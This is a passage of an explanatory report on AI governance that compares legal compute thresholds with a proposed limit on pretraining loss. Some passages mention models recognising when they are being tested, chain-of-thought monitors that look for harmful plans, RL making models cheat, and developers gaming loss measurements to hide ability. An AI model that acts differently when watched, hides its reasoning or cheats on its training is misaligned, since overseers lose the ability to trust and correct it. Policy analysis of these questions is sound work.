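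Forecasts of the size of training runs, by contrast, have been too high. Cotra assumed a $1 billion run by 2025, and *AI 2027* projected a public model trained with 10^27 operations by the end of that year. In 2026, Anthropic was still advancing the frontier with some models that took less than a tenth of that compute. Models have become more capable without each one needing a far larger training run than the last. This matters to anyone who uses the size of a training run to judge what a model can do.

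## Compute thresholds in law and the proposal to limit pretraining loss

Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York use the size of a training run to decide which AI models need extra safety measures. The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations and the two states' is 10^26. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, so a threshold at that level misses some of the strongest models on the market. In November 2026, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. Such a limit would cover models that are capable because of more efficient pretraining, but it would miss capability gains from RL and inference.

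### What the thresholds trigger

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the first prominent threshold. A company that used more than 10^26 operations to train a model had to tell the federal government about the training run, its protections against theft and the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23 operations.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can argue that its model poses no such risk. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk based on other evidence,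 such as benchmark results or the number of users, and it can change the threshold without a new law.

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its developer must publish a transparency report when releasing the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. A developer with annual revenue of more than $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. State officials will review the definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can change them.

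New York's RAISE Act is similar, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it after legislators agreed to amendments that largely adopted California's definitions.

| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order | 10^26 | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Duties began in August 2025, enforcement powers in August 2026 |
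| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

### Compute as a first filter

The governance researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended these thresholds in their 2024 paper "Training Compute Thresholds". They argued that training compute is the best first filter available because it correlates with a model's abilities, is easy to measure and is known before anyone uses the model. They thought it too imprecise to determine which precautions a model needs, so they recommended that regulators use it to pick out models for a closer look and then rely on tests of what those models can do.

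A developer can estimate its compute from its own plans. If it books 50,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip can do 10^15 operations a second but runs at 40% of that speed, the run will take about 1.6 × 10^26 operations. Small developers fall outside the rules because they can't afford such a run. At the rental price used earlier, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million, so a university laboratory can be sure without legal advice that California's threshold does not affect it.

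Sara Hooker criticized the thresholds in her 2024 paper "On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy". She mainly argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a number fixed in law will soon be wrong. She recommended thresholds that are updated as the field changes, combined with other measures of risk.

Estimates of algorithmic progress suggest how quickly a fixed compute threshold goes out of date. Suppose methods improve threefold a year, which is towards the low end of the outside estimates. A model that needed 10^26 operations to train when Biden signed his order would need only about 3 × 10^24 in December 2026, which is below even the EU's threshold. At a sixfold rate, it would need about 4 × 10^23.

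Whether lawmakers should raise or lower the threshold depends on its purpose. To keep covering every model with a certain dangerous ability, they would have to lower it as methods improve, which would bring in more and more developers, including some with small budgets. They would have to raise it as the leading models took more compute if the aim were to cover only those few models. Hooker's moving threshold suits this second purpose better.

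Toby Ord raised a different problem in his 2025 essay "Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance". A customer can make a finished model perform better by paying for longer reasoning, which measures of training compute don't capture. MIRI estimates that a model trained with 10^25 operations could perform like one trained with 10^26 if it used about 25 times as much inference compute, at least until longer reasoning stopped helping. Safety tests with short answers would then understate what the model could do for a customer with a large budget.

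Ord also saw an advantage in this shift. If a model needs a lot of inference compute to be dangerous, someone who steals its parameters but has few chips gains less from them.

### Most Claude models fall below 10^26

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic gave critics of the thresholds their best evidence so far when it said that most of the year's Claude models took less than 10^26 operations to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) attributes the statement to the company's chief science officer, Kaplan. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarises what Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the same day about its meaning for regulation.

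McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 could miss some capable models. He said that relying on this threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, outside the rules. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. A company is fairly credible when it asks for a rule that would burden it more than its rivals, but no outsider can check Anthropic's claim about efficiency.

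The statement does not exempt Anthropic from California's law. A company that has trained even one model above the threshold, and has enough revenue, must still publish its risk framework. But the duties that apply to individual models, such as the transparency report, do not cover a Claude model trained with less than 10^26 operations.

The threshold may still cover Anthropic's strongest models, since the statement concerns only "most" of the models released in 2026. In a comment under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov points out that the statement is consistent with the Mythos and Fable models having exceeded the threshold, and he guesses that several of the Opus models were below it. If he is right, California's rule still covers the company's largest models but misses others that were at the frontier when they were released.

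### What counts as training compute

Whether a model crosses a threshold depends partly on which operations the law includes.

| Type of compute | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Included | Included |
| Fine-tuning and RL | Included | Included |
| Generating synthetic training data | Included | Not mentioned |
| Answering users' questions | Not included | Not included |

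Biden's order referred only to the computing power used to train a model and did not go into these details. New York's amended law is close to California's. The version that New York's legislature first passed also covered some models distilled from a frontier model, because distillation can give a small model much of a large one's ability with far less compute.

Whether synthetic data counts could determine if a model crosses a compute threshold. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^25 operations for pretraining, 3 × 10^25 for RL and 2 × 10^25 to generate training text. The total is 1.1 × 10^26 by the EU's method, but only 9 × 10^25 if generating the text does not count. The developer could therefore argue that its model is below California's threshold.

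RL also needs its own calculation, since the 6ND rule covers only pretraining. A model with N parameters uses about 2N operations to generate each token of an attempt, and another 6N if it trains on that token. A model with 100 billion parameters that generates 10 trillion tokens and trains on all of them would use about 8 × 10^24 operations, which is 80% of the EU's threshold before counting any pretraining.

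Both laws count an operation the same whether a developer uses it for pretraining or for RL, although a model learns very different amounts from the two. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), another essay by Ord, estimates that a model can learn 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour from RL than from pretraining. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on its prediction of every token, whereas in RL it may write tens of thousands of tokens and receive a single score.

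RL operations still matter. As DeepSeek's R1 showed, further training that uses little compute can add a lot of ability, and it would barely count toward a threshold. Later, when a developer has used up those gains, a great deal of RL compute could count toward the same threshold while adding little ability.

Anthropic's compute figure for its models is below 10^26 even with RL and all other training after pretraining included, according to a social media clarification that backslashN reports.

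### Pachocki's proposal

Pachocki wants developers to measure what pretraining has achieved instead of how much compute went into it. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage of his post, which proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" that developers would promise not to cross until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. A standard would state the first limit and the specific milestone needed to pass it, and further limits would follow.

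Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which are programs that read a model's written reasoning for signs that it is planning something harmful. He expects transformative new abilities once loss falls to about 0.68 to 0.70. He also expects the main methods of checking a model's behaviour to work less well at that point, for example because models would more often recognise that they are being tested. He therefore also wants developers to agree on how to evaluate such models, and to challenge one another's safety arguments, before anyone first uses the models.

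Loss has an advantage over compute here because, in his view, surprising new abilities come mainly from better compression, and loss measures compression no matter how much of the research AI systems do themselves. If AI agents found a method that made training ten times as efficient, a developer could build a much better model without crossing a compute threshold, but the model would still have a lower loss. Cotra, Denain and their colleague Cunningham found that OpenAI's loss fell quickly in 2026, which makes this a practical concern.

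Sam Altman endorsed the idea and hoped the field could agree on common limits. After critics raised measurement problems, several OpenAI employees said the company had not made a specific proposal. Pachocki had not specified a numerical limit or who would decide when a developer had reached the milestone.

### Four difficulties and a date that nobody can set

According to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), Pachocki himself named four difficulties with limiting pretraining loss: loss is hard to compare across laboratories, it is detached from evaluations that people can act on, it leaves out advances beyond pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go.

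The first problem is the easiest to fix. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's tokenizer produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a single limit on loss per token would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit even if they were no better. Measuring loss in bits per byte would remove this problem, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily make a shared test set. Don't Worry About the Vase suggests that comparisons between companies can wait, because the change in each company's own loss from model to model matters most at first.

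The second, more serious difficulty is that a developer cannot tell from a loss of 0.70 whether its model can hack into a bank or help someone make a pathogen, and so cannot use the loss to decide which precautions to take.

The unknown floor makes it hard to predict how much time a limit would give safety researchers. An earlier calculation, with an assumed exponent of 0.15, showed how much more effective compute a developer would need to lower its loss from 0.76 to 0.69. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, which is also an assumption, the developer would reach a limit of 0.69 after these times:

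| Assumed floor | Increase in effective compute | Time until the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 times | 3.5 months |
| 0.50 | 8 times | 11 months |
| 0.60 | 46 times | 21 months |

An industry that chose 0.69 as its first limit could therefore have either a few months or almost two years to prepare. Larsen and colleagues are not very concerned about this uncertainty, or about the lack of a link to evaluations, because they think developers should slow down now anyway. Both are still problems for someone who wants a limit to apply only when models become dangerous.

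### Gaming the number

Larsen and colleagues also point out that a developer could raise a model's measured loss without making the model less useful. Their extreme example is a model that gives zero probability to every token containing the letter Z. Its loss on ordinary text would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

An auditor would notice that at once, but a milder version might be harder to detect. A developer could train a model to give a probability of one in a million to certain tokens that make up 0.5% of the test text. The loss on each of those tokens would be 13.8, which would add about 0.07 to the average and make a model with a loss of 0.69 appear to have a loss of 0.76.

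Auditors could look for such tricks by reading the training code and data. They could also briefly train the model further to bring out any ability the developer had hidden. Some cases would still be hard to judge. A developer might have good reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in missing words, and either could change the model's loss on the standard test. Davidmanheim agrees that a developer could cheat, but thinks most other plausible measures would be easier to manipulate.

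### Research that piles up behind a limit

Another problem with limiting loss is that research would continue, and developers would keep finding better training methods that they could not fully use. If methods improved threefold a year and a limit lasted two years, a developer could increase its effective compute ninefold on the day the limit ended, without adding any chips. OpenAI's acceleration in 2026 may have been a mild example of this, if it came from applying two years of stored research at once.

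A company could also break the agreement and catch up quickly, or a rival could steal the unused methods. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks theft by China would probably end the slowdown suddenly. He would rather limit the compute companies use or make them wait before deploying new models.

Larsen and colleagues reply that almost every way of slowing AI builds up something that could speed up progress later. If companies moved chips away from research, they could later move them back, and if they delayed releases, they would accumulate stronger models in private. A temporary limit does harm overall only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained. Developers might also lift the limit gradually, or keep it.

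They conclude that the proposal is worth adopting even as it stands, if a reasonable third party judges compliance. They expect auditors to notice the worst cheating and developers to improve the standard over time. They would support it much more strongly if it also restricted research on pretraining methods. Such a restriction would deal with the stored research but would be far harder to enforce than a limit on finished models, because testing a new idea may take only a small experiment.

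### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan objects to a limit based on pretraining loss because loss leaves out much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expects such a limit to push laboratories towards more RL. Lorica, drawing on Anthropic's post, adds that laboratories could use the time under the limit to find better ways to train models.

OpenAI's models illustrate the objection that a limit on pretraining loss can miss ability. If developers had agreed in 2024 not to train models below a pretraining loss of 0.90, OpenAI could not have built GPT-4.5, but it could still have built o3, a stronger model whose loss was just above the limit.

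A limit on pretraining loss could be harmful as well as incomplete, because it could lead developers to rely more on RL. The limit is meant to give safety researchers more time, but Anthropic's research on cheating models showed that RL can make models harder to trust.

Ivanov offers the only numerical estimate of how much a limit would slow progress. If his result for models with downloadable parameters holds for other models, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. But the companies that made the models he studied were free to improve pretraining. Under a limit, they would put the same money and staff into other kinds of training, so the slowdown might well be smaller.

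The main dispute is over how long such gains could continue. Khatri and colleagues found that the performance ceiling for RL rose with the size of the base model, which suggests that RL on a fixed base would eventually stop improving performance. Larsen and colleagues think that today's base models may already be good enough for further training to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then help build still smarter systems despite the limit on pretraining loss.

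Kaplan does not reject common measures. He offered to work with others on them, and wrote that a complete system for pacing AI development would have to make up for the drawbacks of loss. His main aim is to avoid AI systems improving themselves without human oversight. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking this more directly, through three measurements:

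- how much AI research AI systems do themselves
- how well people oversee the actions of AI agents
- how a company divides its compute

The third could show whether a developer had moved chips from pretraining to RL in response to a limit. None of the three shows how capable a model is. Don't Worry About the Vase complained in late November that Anthropic preferred capability tests but had not named one to use instead of perplexity.

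### Which changes each rule survives

A compute threshold and a loss limit fail under different changes in scaling.

| Change | Compute threshold | Loss limit |
|---|---|---|
| Better methods or a better split of the budget | Misses more capable models | Registers the improvement |
| Shortage of new text | May cover large runs that gained little | Registers the smaller improvement |
| Higher floor than expected | Still counts the operations | May be set too low for any model to reach |
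| More RL | Counts the operations, but not their effect | Does not register it |
| Longer reasoning in use | Does not register it | Does not register it |

Gopher and Chinchilla illustrate the difference in the first row. DeepMind trained both with roughly the same compute, so almost any compute threshold would have covered both or neither. Chinchilla was clearly the stronger model, and a limit on loss could have separated them.

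Much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently, which is the change a compute threshold handles worst. This is why a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, called perplexity "directionally much better than just compute" in remarks quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase.

A shift to RL would give compute thresholds an advantage over a limit on pretraining loss. If a developer kept the same base model and spent ten times its pretraining compute on RL, total training compute would rise elevenfold and might cross a legal threshold, but the base model's loss would not change. Measuring the finished model's loss would not fix this, because RL often makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text even as it gets better at solving problems.

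A regulator that used both training compute and pretraining loss would catch more cases than one that used either alone, because a developer would have to keep its training run small and its loss high to avoid attention. But the developer could still build a strong model by applying a modest amount of RL to an older base model, so neither measure can replace tests of the finished model.

### What an inspector would need

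An inspector can check compute partly from outside, through chip sales, cloud contracts and data centre electricity use. This gets harder as the threshold falls, because far more sites have enough chips to reach it. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 32,000 H100 chips for 90 days at 40% of full speed, while a run of 10^25 takes about 3,200.

backslashN sees Anthropic's figures as very bad news for international agreements that depend on checking compute. One such plan, called Plan A, would make better training methods public, on the assumption that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to make dangerous use of them. If a frontier model needs less than 10^26 operations, unmonitored clusters could become dangerous much sooner than the plan assumes. They may be already.

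To check a model's loss, an inspector needs access to the model itself, including the probabilities that the base model gives to each token of a text too new for any developer to have trained on. Ivanov measured loss this way for open models, using text from after their training cutoffs and correcting for their different tokenizers. For a closed model, the inspector would also have to confirm that the base model on the test machine is the one behind the company's products. To rule out gaming, the inspector would need to see the training code and data, which are among a developer's most closely guarded secrets.

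A developer can forecast a model's final loss from small runs, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, and track the actual loss during training, so it could stop a run before the loss crosses a limit. Many dangerous abilities, by contrast, show up only when someone tests the finished model.

Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. They could verify its compute and loss, and see how much RL it does. But the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative in its October assessment, so governments and competitors might have to trust the evaluators' findings without seeing the evidence.
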